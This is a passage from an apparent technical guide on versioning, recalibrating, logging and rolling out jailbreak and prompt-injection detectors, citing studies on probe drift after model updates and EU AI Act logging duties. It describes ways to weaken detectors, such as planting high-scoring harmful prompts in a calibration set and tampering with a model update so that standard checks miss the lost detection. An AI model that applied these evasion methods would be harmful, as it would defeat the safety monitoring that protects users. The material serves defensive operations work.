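Berlin tested the conversion on card-fraud data, using 59,706 legitimate transactions to fit it and another 139,315 to check it:

| Target false-positive rate | Raw score at that target | Rate on the new transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0036 | 1.023% |
| 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.1005% |
| 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.0093% |

Guessing a new threshold is risky because the same proportional cut in false alarms can require very different changes to the threshold. Cutting this detector's false alarms to a tenth required raising the threshold from 0.0036 to 0.0207, and cutting them to a tenth again required raising it to 0.9993. The false alarm rate at 0.9993 is imprecise because it is based on 13 flagged transactions, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%.

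The experiment used one simple fraud detector and one random split of the data. It didn't follow a detector through successive releases, so it is stronger evidence for the conversion than for the claim that customers' thresholds will keep their meaning for years. Shire and Kim provide some evidence from actual updates, but the updates were to the protected model, not the detector. In nine tests, re-setting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its 1% target. Those averages cover many random splits, and the false-positive rate from a single threshold set on 1,000 prompts could easily be off by half.

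Stored prompts also go out of date. If customers start sending longer documents or working in a new language, the false-positive rate will change even with the same detector and threshold. The operator should refresh the set before each update and run both versions on it, to avoid mistaking a change in traffic for an effect of the new version.

Re-setting the threshold controls only the false-positive rate. In one of Shire and Kim's tests, the detector caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the update with the threshold re-set. The operator therefore has to repeat the attack test at the new threshold before deciding whether to update.

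It also has to count churn again. Suppose the operator in the 100,000-prompt example lowers the new version's threshold to keep the old 1% rate, so that it flags 1,000 prompts instead of 900. If the old version had flagged 30 of the extra 100, both versions flag 430 prompts, and each flags 570 that the other passes. The false-positive rates are identical and McNemar's test gives a z of zero, but the update blocks 570 prompts that used to pass, up from 500 before the threshold change.

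## Keeping past decisions reproducible when other parts change

A customer whose routine prompt stops working after an update may ask why, and an auditor may ask the operator to repeat a test from last spring. Good records are usually enough to answer the customer, even if the operator never pinned the detector. Repeating the test requires the old version of the detector. To compare results from different months, the operator needs either to use one version throughout or to have a set of prompts that both versions have scored.

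### Explaining, rerunning and comparing

Suppose a prompt scored 0.62 in March and 0.74 in April, with a threshold of 0.70 in both months. If the operator logged the scores, the threshold and the version numbers, it can tell the customer that a new detector version caused the April block. The operator can't tell from the log which words raised the score. To find out, it would have to reword the prompt and score each variant on both versions.

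Saved results also can't show how an old version would have treated a prompt it never received. After an incident, an operator may want to know whether the detector it ran in March would have caught an attack discovered in June. Finding out requires running the March version on that attack, so the operator must have pinned that version and still be able to run it.

Comparisons across months are harder without a pin, but still possible. Suppose the invented service flagged 11,000 requests a day in March and 13,000 in April. If the detector and its settings stayed the same, the traffic must have changed. If the application followed an alias, the cause could be the traffic, a new version or both. An operator that stored a random sample of March traffic can run both versions on it, as long as both are still available. If the old version flags 1.1% of the sample and the new one flags 1.3%, the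 new version alone would explain the rise.

### What to record with each decision

A log entry should let someone reconstruct what the detector received, what it returned and what the application did:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The version that ran, down to the patch, container or commit | An alias may point to another version next month |
| The alias or template that the application requested | It shows whether the operator or the provider chose the version |
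| The score, if the service returns one, and the threshold | Together they show how close the decision was |
| Each filter's result and the application's action | The block may come from a filter that the version number doesn't cover |
| The tokenizer, the length limit and the way the application split the text | The same document can get a different decision when split differently |
| Other settings, such as the service tier | They can change without a new detector version |
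| The region and time | Aliases differ by region, and a provider may revise a version without renumbering it |
| The protected model, its system prompt and its message format | They affect whether a missed attack succeeds and, for some detectors, the score itself |
| The input, or a hash of it | Without it, nobody can confirm which text the decision concerned |

On Model Armor, an operator can copy the version number and alias from each response into its own log. This is more reliable than looking up the template later, because someone may have edited it since. In Google Cloud's sample response, the jailbreak result is "no match" without a numerical score, so an operator with only that response couldn't tell how close the prompt came to being blocked.

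Logging the version can also reveal that a pin isn't working. Applications that call Google's Gemini models through its Agent Platform can use project-wide Model Armor settings, which follow Stable by default. A call overrides these settings only if it names a template in the same region. An operator could create a template pinned to v3, forget to name it in the call, and discover the mistake only from the logged version after Stable moves to v4.

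An operator that hosts its own detector should also record the hardware and software. Shire and Kim ran one language model on two types of graphics card and compared its internal values, which some detectors use as input. The values matched exactly at only 1 of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate of the classifiers that use them changed by less than 0.3% in relative terms. A rerun on different hardware should therefore give almost the same overall rates, although a prompt that scores very close to the threshold could get a different decision. Software details are easy to overlook. The study's own records list package versions only from 25 September 2026 onwards, after some of the experiments had been run.

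### Retired versions and stored prompts

Customers can't rerun a hosted version after it retires, because they never had the weights. On Model Armor, a rerun may appear to work because Stable takes over from a retired version. An operator that repeats a v2 test the day after v2 retires will get a full set of results from a different detector, so it should check the version in every response before labelling the results. Decisions saved before the retirement can still serve as a baseline for later versions if the operator also kept the prompts.

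Stored prompts make these comparisons possible, but they may contain medical details, source code or passwords. A hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the text, is a safer record for most traffic. Identical texts always have the same hash, so if a customer supplies a prompt they say the service blocked on Tuesday, the operator can hash it and look for a match in Tuesday's log.

Someone who steals a log of hashed prompts can hash likely prompts and look for matches, so the calculation should include a secret key. A single extra space also changes the hash. When Shire and Kim checked their training and test sets for overlap, they found eight pairs of prompts that matched only after they ignored capitals and spacing. A detector can't score a hash, so an operator that stores only hashes can't test a new version on old traffic or use that traffic to reset a threshold.

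As a compromise, the operator can log a keyed hash and the decision details for every request, and keep the full text of only a much smaller reviewed sample. At one kilobyte per entry, six months of the invented service's log would take up about 180 gigabytes, so storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. The operator can remove personal details from the sample, restrict access to it and set a deletion date. Removing a name or an account number can change a prompt's score, so the operator should score the edited text again before using it as a baseline.

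### Record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties cover only systems it classifies as high-risk, which usually excludes ordinary customer-service chatbots. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, and the National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as certain medical devices, or safety components of such products.

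The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop or market these systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates.

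None of the three articles mentions jailbreak detectors, but the duties could apply to a detector that is part of a high-risk system, such as one that screens documents for an assistant that ranks job applicants. If the system automatically logs the detector's decisions, those logs may fall under the six-month rule. The articles don't specifically require recording detector versions, scores or thresholds. Article 12 specifies recording input data only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and only when the input led to a match, so it doesn't generally require storing every prompt.

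A detector might itself also count as a safety component. The amended definition includes components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and components whose failure endangers people or property. A detector that stops injected instructions from changing a medical device's behaviour might qualify. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. However, that exclusion concerns critical infrastructure, and a recital is only a non-binding aid to interpreting the law.

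None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new detector version counts as a significant design change, so an operator of one of these earlier systems should ask the system's provider before updating the detector.

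A different part of the Act already matters to providers of image and video generators. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The regulation's explanatory text lists prompt guardrails among the possible safeguards and calls for providers to correct reported misuse. A record of which detector version ran, and when the provider replaced it, would help show how the provider responded to those reports, though this part of the Act doesn't require one.

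Where people review flagged requests, detector logs record only part of how a decision was made. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions isn't enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The operator of a review queue can also record what the reviewer saw and decided.

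### When the protected model changes

If a detector is a probe, updating the protected model can change the detector's decisions even with complete records and a strict pin. A probe's input is the numbers that the model computes at one of its layers while processing a prompt.

In their November 2026 study of this problem, Shire and Kim trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and chose a threshold that flagged 1% of a separate set of legitimate prompts. They then replaced the model with its successor and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates to public models, two of them on a second dataset, which made 18 main cases. To reduce the effect of chance, they averaged each result over 1,000 random splits of the legitimate prompts, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it.

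The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from switching Mistral-7B, a small open model, from its base version to one trained to follow instructions. The same switch raised the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 39.6% to 79.1%. On the hypothetical service, users would immediately notice the rise in false alarms from about 10,100 to 151,000 a day.

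The one drop in detection would be harder to notice. When a later Mistral release replaced an earlier one, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but the false-positive rate also fell, by about 94%. If the hypothetical service's 1,000 daily attacks followed the same pattern, it would miss 635 a day instead of 262 while receiving fewer complaints about false blocks.

#### Why AUROC misses the change

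AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the 18 main cases, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. In the case with the largest rise in false positives, it fell from 0.9170 to 0.9112.

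A model update can change a detector's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate prompts that reach the threshold, without changing its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose legitimate prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, harmful and legitimate alike, the order and AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags about 15% of legitimate prompts.

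In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed too. Shire and Kim modelled both changes by converting each old score *s* as follows:

new score = new mean + (*s* − old mean) × (new standard deviation / old standard deviation)

The second phase of the study tested this model on 63 combinations of update and layer. Its estimate of the change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of them, compared with 46 for a model that only shifted the scores. The formula uses scores from after the update, so it explains the change but can't predict it.

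The practical alternative to AUROC is to run stored legitimate prompts through the updated model and count how many are flagged. In tests at many layers in the first phase, this check detected 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 88.6% of the others. A rule based on a large fall in AUROC, or a low AUROC after the update, detected 1.9% of the cases with such a change in the false-positive rate.

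#### Two phases with different updates

The study's two phases gave very different failure counts:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Six from a base model to an instruction-following one, one between base models | Four new releases of instruction-following models, five steps in training such models |
| Prompt format | Raw text | The model's own chat format, except for one base model |
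| Choice of updates | No rule set in advance | A rule set before any test scores existed |
| Main cases | 9 | 9 |
| False-positive rate at least doubled | 8 | 2 |
| False-positive rate at least halved | 0 | 1 |

The phases also differed in prompt format, datasets and how Shire and Kim chose the updates, so comparing them doesn't show that updates between finished chat models are safer. The second phase is closer to what most operators do when they replace one chat model with another, but both large rises in that phase came from updates that changed the text around the user's message as well as the weights. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, for example, added a default system message.

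The results also depend on how the probe reads the prompt. The main tests averaged the model's internal values over the prompt. When Shire and Kim used only the last position in the second phase, none of the false-positive rates doubled, but two that hadn't previously fallen by half now did. The models were all open and had at most 9 billion parameters, so the failure counts can't be used to forecast results for a large commercial model.

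Operators that fine-tune their own model face the same problem. Shire and Kim trained copies of Mistral-7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety examples. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate averaged 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. More training didn't increase the damage, so operators can't assume a brief fine-tune is harmless. Each result comes from a single training run.

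#### Re-setting the threshold safely

Re-setting the threshold on stored legitimate prompts restores the false-positive rate but not always the detection rate, as is also the case after a detector update. On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, the probe for the first Mistral update caught 71.3% of harmful prompts before the update and 62.6% after the threshold was re-set. In most of the other cases, detection returned to about its old level or rose above it.

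The stored prompts have to resemble the traffic for which the operator set the original threshold, and attackers must not be able to add to them. Shire and Kim tested replacing ten of the 1,000 prompts with harmful ones that the probe scores very highly. Those ten account for every flag that a 1% target allows, so the new threshold is far too high and the probe flags only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. On the invented service, it would catch between 6 and 17 of the 1,000 daily attacks. False alarms would almost disappear, so the operator could think the repair had worked.

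Planting five prompts in the stored set cut detection by at least 10 percentage points in four of the nine cases. Shire and Kim assumed the attacker could write to the set and didn't show that anyone has this access in practice. But an operator that refreshes the set from live traffic without reviewing the prompts lets every user add to it. The operator should restrict who can edit the set, log each change, and save a hash of the approved copy.

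Using unreviewed live traffic is also risky even when no one tampers with it. One method in the study set the new threshold so that the probe flagged the same share of recent traffic as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of that traffic, the method raised the threshold too far, and the probe caught only 20.5% to 32.0% of them. An operator using this method would therefore weaken its detector during a wave of attacks.

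Counting flags on legitimate prompts can also miss problems. In another experiment, Shire and Kim gave an attacker control of the model update. For one of three targeted categories of harm, the attacker reduced detection in three of five attempts without triggering the AUROC check or a check based on legitimate prompts. Testing on a private set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed all three of those attempts. Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attacks and didn't test an attacker who knew about it. The result is still a good reason to test both legitimate prompts and known attacks from every important category after a model update.

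#### Detectors that read only text

A pinned detector such as Prompt Guard reads only text, so changing the protected model doesn't affect its scores. If the text, its preparation, the detector's weights and the threshold stay the same, so does the decision, apart from small numerical differences between machines. A separately hosted detector that receives only text can't be a probe, because a probe reads the protected model's internal activity. Safeguards built into a hosted model might be probes, so the operator should ask the provider whether they are and whether the provider re-checks their thresholds after each model update.

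A model update can still change the text a detector receives if the detector screens the model's replies, tool calls or document summaries, because the new model may write them differently. The detector would give the same score to the same text, but its false-positive rate could change. The operator can check this by running the pinned detector on both models' outputs for the same requests.

The harm from a missed attack also depends on the protected model. A new model may resist an injection that fooled the old one, or follow one that the old model ignored. It may also have more tools, so an injection that once produced a strange sentence could now make the model send an email. The detector's miss rate would stay the same in each case, so after a model update the operator should repeat its test of missed attacks against the application, with the new model's tools and permissions.

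## Choosing between a fixed version, a stable channel and the latest version

After testing a new version, an operator knows roughly how many more attacks it catches and how many legitimate requests it newly blocks. Whether to update then depends on how much harm missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests do, how much money and effort the update takes, and how long the operator would otherwise wait for the next release. Suppliers and researchers disagree about the best general policy, partly because they have different deployments in mind.

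### Three positions

In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang tells developers to name exact versions, never "latest", and to repeat their security tests before every upgrade. Zang works at Promptfoo, which makes testing tools and so benefits when developers test more. In the main example, a customer's AI agent moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, and its resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71% because the newer model followed instructions planted in documents more literally. The customer upgraded the protected model, not a detector, but successive detector versions have shown similar losses on some attacks. Zang says an output classifier, tighter control of the agent's tools and a new system prompt fixed the problem, and doesn't mention going back to GPT-4o.

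Google Cloud suggests a fixed version for mission-critical systems but defaults to a vetted stable channel. Other customers find many of a release's faults before it reaches that channel, but improvements also arrive later. Model Armor's v3 spent 116 days as Latest. If it had caught 39 more attacks a day at the invented service, an operator on Stable would have missed those 4,524 attacks while waiting.

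Ming and colleagues at Sangfor argue for continuous updates. They describe most detectors as frozen at release and therefore always behind, since new attacks appear within days and a manual update takes Sangfor up to a couple of weeks. Their automated process is much faster, but before release a new version must still reach an F1 of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. This test protects Sangfor's customers on average, but it can't show whether a particular customer's routine prompts will stop working.

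In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) at Cisco say that a detector needs constant updates, but warn that a retrained model may block inputs it used to allow and disrupt customers' work. Cisco therefore never alters a released version. It runs each new version beside the old one and moves customers over gradually, with model updates taking days to weeks. An operator whose supplier works this way can stay on a fixed version without delaying updates for other customers.

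All four accept that someone has to test a new version before it makes decisions on live traffic. They differ mainly on who should test it and how long the operator should wait. The right choice depends on drawbacks that vary widely between deployments.

### A rule for a single update

System administrators have long faced a similar choice with software patches. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, proposed installing a patch as soon as:

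chance of a bad patch × cost of recovery + cost of patching ≤ chance of a breach × cost of a breach

The left side falls over time, because other users discover the faulty patches. The right side rises as attack tools spread.

A detector makes errors every day, so its operator can compare daily costs instead of the chance of one breach:

daily gain = (attacks per day × fall in miss rate × expected harm per miss) + (legitimate requests per day × fall in false-positive rate × cost per false block)

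If the new version raises either rate, that term is negative. The operator should update when:

daily gain × days until the next chance to update > one-off cost + (chance of a bad release × its cost until reversed)

The one-off cost covers testing and the disruption from changed decisions. Even if the false-positive rate stays the same, some customers will have to rewrite prompts that used to pass, and support staff will have to answer their complaints. The operator should count a lasting change in the false-positive rate only in the daily gain.

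The period for counting an update's benefits ends at the next chance to update, because a later release would replace this one anyway. If a better version will arrive in four months, an update that needs a year for its benefits to outweigh the drawbacks of switching is a poor choice.

Suppose the update costs the invented service $20,000 and prevents 39 misses a day, the gap between a frozen and a regularly retrained jailbreak detector in Piet and colleagues' data. If the expected harm per miss is $1, the service saves $39 a day and recovers the cost in 513 days. If it is $50, the service saves $1,950 a day and recovers the cost in about 10 days.

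Now suppose the new version also blocks 0.05 percentage points more legitimate requests. That is about 500 a day, and at $0.50 each they cost $250:

| Expected harm per miss (illustration) | Daily gain, same false-positive rate | Payback | Daily gain, 0.05 points more false blocks | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $39 | 513 days | −$211 | Never |
| $10 | $390 | 51 days | $140 | 143 days |
| $50 | $1,950 | 10 days | $1,700 | 12 days |

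The extra false blocks hardly matter at $50 and rule out the update at $1. At $10, they reverse the decision if the next release is 116 days away, the interval between Model Armor's v3 and v4. Over that period, the service would gain about $45,000 without the extra blocks, more than twice the cost of the update, but only about $16,000 with them, which is less than the update costs. Before rejecting the update, the operator should check whether a new threshold removes the extra blocks and how much it would reduce detection.

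### The chance of a bad release

Nobody seems to have published the share of detector releases that operators had to roll back. Data on software patches provide a rough substitute. Beattie and colleagues examined 112 security patches from 1999 to 2001 and found that vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of them (18%).

Suppose a detector release has the same 18% chance of being bad, and a bad one wrongly blocks an extra 1% of legitimate requests. At $0.50 per block, a bad release costs the invented service about $5,000 a day. If the operator reverses it after two days, the expected cost is about $1,800 (18% of $10,000), which lengthens the payback at $50 per miss by only a day. If the operator takes 30 days, the expected cost is about $27,000, more than the update itself, and payback takes 24 days. Noticing and reversing a bad release quickly may therefore matter more than accurately estimating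 how often one occurs.

Waiting also lowers the risk. For half of the faulty patches, the problem became public within about 17 days, although the slowest took 500 days. Beattie and colleagues found that the risk levelled off noticeably after 10 days and again after 30, and suggested patching at one of those points. Google's 116 days is much longer than either. An operator could instead wait a few weeks after a release, check for reported problems, and then run its own tests.

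However, other customers' experience is less useful for detectors than for patches. A patch that crashes one server will often crash similar servers, but a detector can work well for most customers and still block a security company's normal requests. Waiting also works only if someone else updates first. Beattie and colleagues joke that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it. A stable channel has the same weakness, since Google relies partly on daily use of Latest to decide which versions to promote.

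### Setting a maximum age for a pin

The decision rule applies to one release at a time. An operator that skips several releases, each for a good reason, can end up with a very old detector. A maximum age prevents this by setting a date on which the operator must test the newest version and either adopt it or record why it is keeping the old one.

The operator can estimate a suitable age by comparing the cost of frequent updates with the cost of extra misses. Suppose an update costs *C*, each miss causes expected harm *h*, and the old version misses *s* more attacks a day with each day that passes. Over a pin of *T* days, the update costs *C*/*T* a day and the extra misses cost an average of *s* × *h* × *T*/2 a day. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

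*T* = √(2*C* / (*s* × *h*))

The frozen detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. At 1,000 attacks a day, that is 53 more misses a day after about 274 days, so *s* is about 0.19. If an update costs $20,000, the best maximum age is 455 days at $1 of harm per miss, 144 days at $10 and 64 days at $50. Because of the square root, overestimating the harm per miss by a factor of four only halves the maximum age.

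The same formula shows when continuous updates make sense. Sangfor had to add a new threat about every four days. At $50 per miss, a four-day maximum age would be right only if an update cost about $77. That wouldn't cover labeling prompts and dealing with customers' complaints, so updates at this pace must be almost fully automated. One way to make updates cheaper, recommended in *Persona Guardrail*, is to treat a new version as a configuration change that a colleague reviews, separate from any change to the software that runs the detector.

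Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) study the problem over many periods in *When to retrain a machine learning model*. They express the cost of an update as a ratio, α = *c* / (*e* × *N*), where *c* is the cost of retraining, *e* the cost of an error and *N* the number of predictions in each period. They prove that the lowest-cost schedule over *T* periods has at most *T* − √(α/*L*) updates, where *L* is the largest difference in error rate between models trained in successive periods and tested on the same data.

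For the invented service's 30,000 attacks a month, α is 0.67 at $1 per miss and 0.013 at $50. If the frozen detector declined at a steady rate, *L* is about 0.0059. Over nine months, the limit on updates is below zero at $1 per miss, so no update is worth its cost. At $50, the limit is 7.5, which allows at most seven updates. The 64-day maximum age would mean about four updates. If most of the decline came in one month, *L* would be larger and the limit higher.

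Regol and colleagues also explain why an operator shouldn't update every time it detects drift. Drift alarms ignore the cost of an update, so they trigger far too many updates when that cost is high. Their alternative forecasts how current and future models will perform, and it outperformed existing methods on five real and two synthetic datasets. But it learns from a history of perhaps 10 to 20 models, while Model Armor has had four numbered versions. Most operators will have too little history for anything more complex than a simple formula.

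The formula assumes the detector's performance declines gradually, so a maximum age for the pinned version gives little protection against a completely new kind of attack. The operator should end the pin early if tests on recent attacks show a sudden rise in misses.

A detector can also raise more false alarms as it ages. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes rules that the company added during past incidents of abuse and never removed. The rules matched patterns that were strongly associated with abuse at the time, but they later matched some legitimate logged-out visitors too. GitHub's rules aren't a trained detector, but a pinned detector can have the same problem if legitimate traffic changes.

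Microsoft offers a built-in form of this policy for language models on Azure. A customer can upgrade when a new default appears, stay on a version until it expires and then upgrade automatically, or opt out of automatic upgrades. A deployment that opts out returns errors once its model retires. The operator of a detector should schedule its own upgrade well before the provider's retirement date, so that the old version is still running when the operator tests the new one.

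Sometimes the provider's retirement date forces an update. In early December 2026, an operator on Model Armor v2 has less than two weeks before Google retires it. The switch will happen even if the operator hasn't tested the new version, so avoiding disruption is no longer a reason to stay on v2. The operator can only choose whether to test first and find the changed decisions before its customers do.

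### Which inputs are guesses

Request volume is the only input the operator can read directly from its logs. The operator can measure the change in the false-positive rate fairly well on stored prompts. The number of attacks and the fall in the miss rate are much less certain, because the operator never sees most of the attacks it misses. With Piet and colleagues' margin of error, the 39 prevented misses could be anywhere from 19 to 59. At $50 per miss, payback would then take between 7 and 21 days, and the operator would make the same decision across that range. At $10, it would take between 34 and 105 days, and the decision could depend on the date of the next release.

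Expected harm per miss is usually the weakest estimate. Beattie and colleagues left the equivalent figure for administrators to determine because it varies so much between sites. A rare disaster can also account for most of the expected harm. If one miss in 10,000 leads to a $500,000 loss and the rest do no damage, the average harm is $50 per miss. An operator with 39 extra misses a day would expect one or two such losses a year, so several months without one are poor evidence that the true average is $1 rather than $50.

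Calculating the cost per miss at which the decision changes is often easier than estimating the actual cost. If the next release is 116 days away, the $20,000 update pays for itself when a miss costs more than $4.42, or more than $10.83 if the extra false blocks are counted. The operator doesn't need to know whether a miss costs $30 or $80, since either justifies the update.

The rule also assumes that preventing a miss prevents the harm it would have caused. A determined attacker who fails once can try again, so a lower miss rate may only delay the damage. An update more reliably prevents harm from attackers who copy a known prompt and give up when it fails.

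### Four kinds of deployment

Patching research supports different policies for different organisations. *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies* (2012) modelled a military and a financial organisation. The military organisation was less sensitive to cost and tended to install network patches as soon as they arrived. Neither organisation installed unscheduled patches to client machines on arrival, because they were too expensive.

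The table applies the decision rule and the maximum-age formula to four deployments, assuming the same $20,000 update cost and no change in false positives. The chatbot and the agent have the same traffic as the invented service, and the internal tool has a thousandth of it.

| Deployment (illustration) | Expected harm per miss | Payback | Maximum age by the formula | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
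| Public chatbot | $1 | 513 days | 455 days | Float on Stable |
| Agent without other safeguards | $410 | 1.3 days | 22 days | Pin, with a short maximum age |
| Agent with approvals for risky actions | $41 | 13 days | 71 days | Pin, with a short maximum age |
| Regulated internal tool | $50 | 28 years | 5.6 years | Pin, with a yearly review |
| Research benchmark | None | Never | No limit | Pin for the whole study |

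#### A public chatbot

A jailbreak usually does limited damage when the chatbot only produces text and can't reach private data or tools. If each miss costs $1, a $20,000 test programme isn't worth repeating for every release. But the operator can follow the Stable channel and let Google do most of the testing. If the operator's share of the work costs $2,000, the update recovers that cost in 51 days.

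False blocks are the main risk because they affect so many users. The operator should keep a set of legitimate prompts to run against the next version while it is still Latest. If that version blocks too many of them, the operator can pin the current version for the 90 days that Google allows after a promotion. The operator may also be able to fix individual mistakes with exclusion rules, which Google Cloud introduced in preview in September 2026. These rules let a customer list words or patterns that the jailbreak filter has wrongly flagged. An attacker who discovers an exclusion could exploit it, so the list should stay short.

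A chatbot needs a stricter policy if its answers could contribute to serious physical harm, because an estimate of $1 per miss would be far too low. Pinning the detector makes more sense if large customers send automated prompts and have contracts that promise consistent behaviour.

#### An agent that reads outside content and can act

An agent that can read and send email may leak private files after a single missed injection. The expected harm from a miss is the chance that the attack works multiplied by the damage if it does. If 41% of missed attacks work, as in Biswas's test on a small undefended model, and each success costs $1,000, a miss costs $410 on average. Each day without the update would cost the hypothetical service about $16,000, so waiting 116 days for a stable channel would cost about $1.9 million.

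The estimate depends heavily on the protected model. At the 0.6% success rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured on commercial models, a miss costs $6, payback takes 85 days and the maximum age is about six months. The operator should measure the success rate on its own agent before choosing a maximum age. The estimate of 39 prevented misses is also less certain here, because it comes from jailbreak data.

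Getting updates sooner doesn't justify automatically using the latest version without testing it. A new version can be worse at detecting the injections that a particular agent receives, as Prompt Guard 2 was on emails and tables, and each additional miss does as much harm as one the update was supposed to prevent. The operator should test each release as soon as it appears, pin the newest version that passes, and set a maximum age of weeks or a few months for the pinned version.

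Other safeguards can reduce the harm from a miss more than a new detector would. Zang recommends giving each tool only the access it needs and credentials that expire quickly, checking every value the model passes to a tool, and requiring approval for risky actions such as sending email or making payments. If approvals stop nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks, the harm per miss falls from $410 to $41. The detector update then takes 13 days to recover its cost instead of 1.3, so the operator has more time to test it. The operator should count only the reduction it has measured, since an approval step does nothing if staff accept every request.

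#### A regulated internal tool with few users

For a tool that gets 1,000 requests and one attack a day, updating would prevent 0.039 misses a day, or about 14 a year. At $50 per miss, it would take 28 years to recover the update's $20,000 cost. To recover it within a year, each miss would have to cost about $1,400. A miss could cost that much if the tool holds medical records or can change a payment, so low traffic alone doesn't justify keeping an old detector.

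Regulation can also make each update require more work. Beattie and colleagues mention that some medical systems must run in a known, certified configuration, which delays patches. If a new detector version means repeating a formal validation, the operator has good reason to combine the update with other planned changes.

The formula's maximum age of 5.6 years is far too long in practice. The decay data cover only nine months, the supplier will probably retire the version sooner, and staff may start using the tool for different work. It is reasonable to review the version at least once a year, and earlier if the tool starts to read documents from outside the organisation. For example, a tool that screens job applications has few users but receives text from anyone who applies, so if it can also act on what it reads, it needs the shorter maximum age of an agent.

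#### A research benchmark

Researchers running a benchmark should pin one detector version for the whole study, preferably one with open weights that they can store. An update during the study would make earlier and later results hard to compare, and it would bring no gain because there are no customers to protect. If the researchers need a hosted detector, they should finish the study before the provider retires that version.

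The results will still become outdated as evidence about current defences. When a new version appears, the researchers can run it on the same prompts and add its results alongside the original ones.

#### When to float on Latest

Always using the latest version suits services where a false alarm does little harm and a missed attack does a lot, such as those where the detector only sends conversations to a review queue. If a false alarm takes a reviewer a minute and doesn't interrupt the user, an unexpected rise in flags is an inconvenience that the operator can correct the same day. The operator should still record which version produced each flag, and return to a fixed version before letting the detector block requests.

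## Introducing a new version and reversing it

Even after thorough tests, an operator can't be sure how a new version will behave on live traffic. The operator can limit the damage from a bad release by introducing the version in stages and deciding in advance which results will stop the rollout. The table shows one such procedure, with example limits for the invented service. Operators should write down their own limits before the first test, because they may be tempted to relax a limit after seeing the result.

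| Step | What it can detect | Who decides | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline tests | Lost detection of known attacks, old false alarms that return | Security lead | More misses on any attack type that could cause serious harm |
| 2. Shadow run | Crashes, delays, changed decisions on live traffic | Engineer who runs the detector | Errors or delays above the service's usual limits |
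| 3. Review of changed decisions | Which users lose access, which attacks now pass | Security and support leads | One customer's false-positive rate doubles |
| 4. Threshold re-set | Whether one threshold can meet both targets | Security lead | No threshold passes the attack test with 1% false positives or fewer |
| 5. Canary | Users' reactions, faults in the code that blocks requests | On-call engineer | More than 120 false alarms in a day at 1% of traffic |
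| 6. Full enforcement | Problems in small groups and rare jobs | An approver who didn't propose the update | The canary's limits, scaled up to all traffic |
| 7. Old version kept ready | Whether reversal works | On-call engineer | A practice reversal fails |

The operator should practise reversing the release before the canary starts. Any of these people can stop the release, but only the approver can restart it.

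### Offline tests and who may approve them

The offline tests, which are the attack test and the comparison on stored legitimate prompts, come first because they can't harm users. Their main weakness is that people adjust a detector after reading its mistakes, and the adjusted detector will then do well on those same examples.

*Persona Guardrail*, published in October 2026, describes how Uber guards against this. In Uber's system, a language model screens each message to or from an AI agent using written lists of what to allow and block. An update usually changes the lists, not the model.

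Before anyone proposes a change, Uber divides its examples into a discovery pool and held-out pools. The proposer can use only the discovery pool. The new lists must then meet preset limits on three held-out pools:

- a "golden" set of clear-cut cases
- an adversarial set of injections, jailbreaks and difficult borderline cases
- a sample of production traffic

Near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign stay in the same pool, so a proposer can't study one variant and then pass the test on another. Uber also limits how many examples come from any one source. The proposer drafts changes but can't alter the labels, approve its own draft or change what runs in production. An independent person reviews every version before it goes live.

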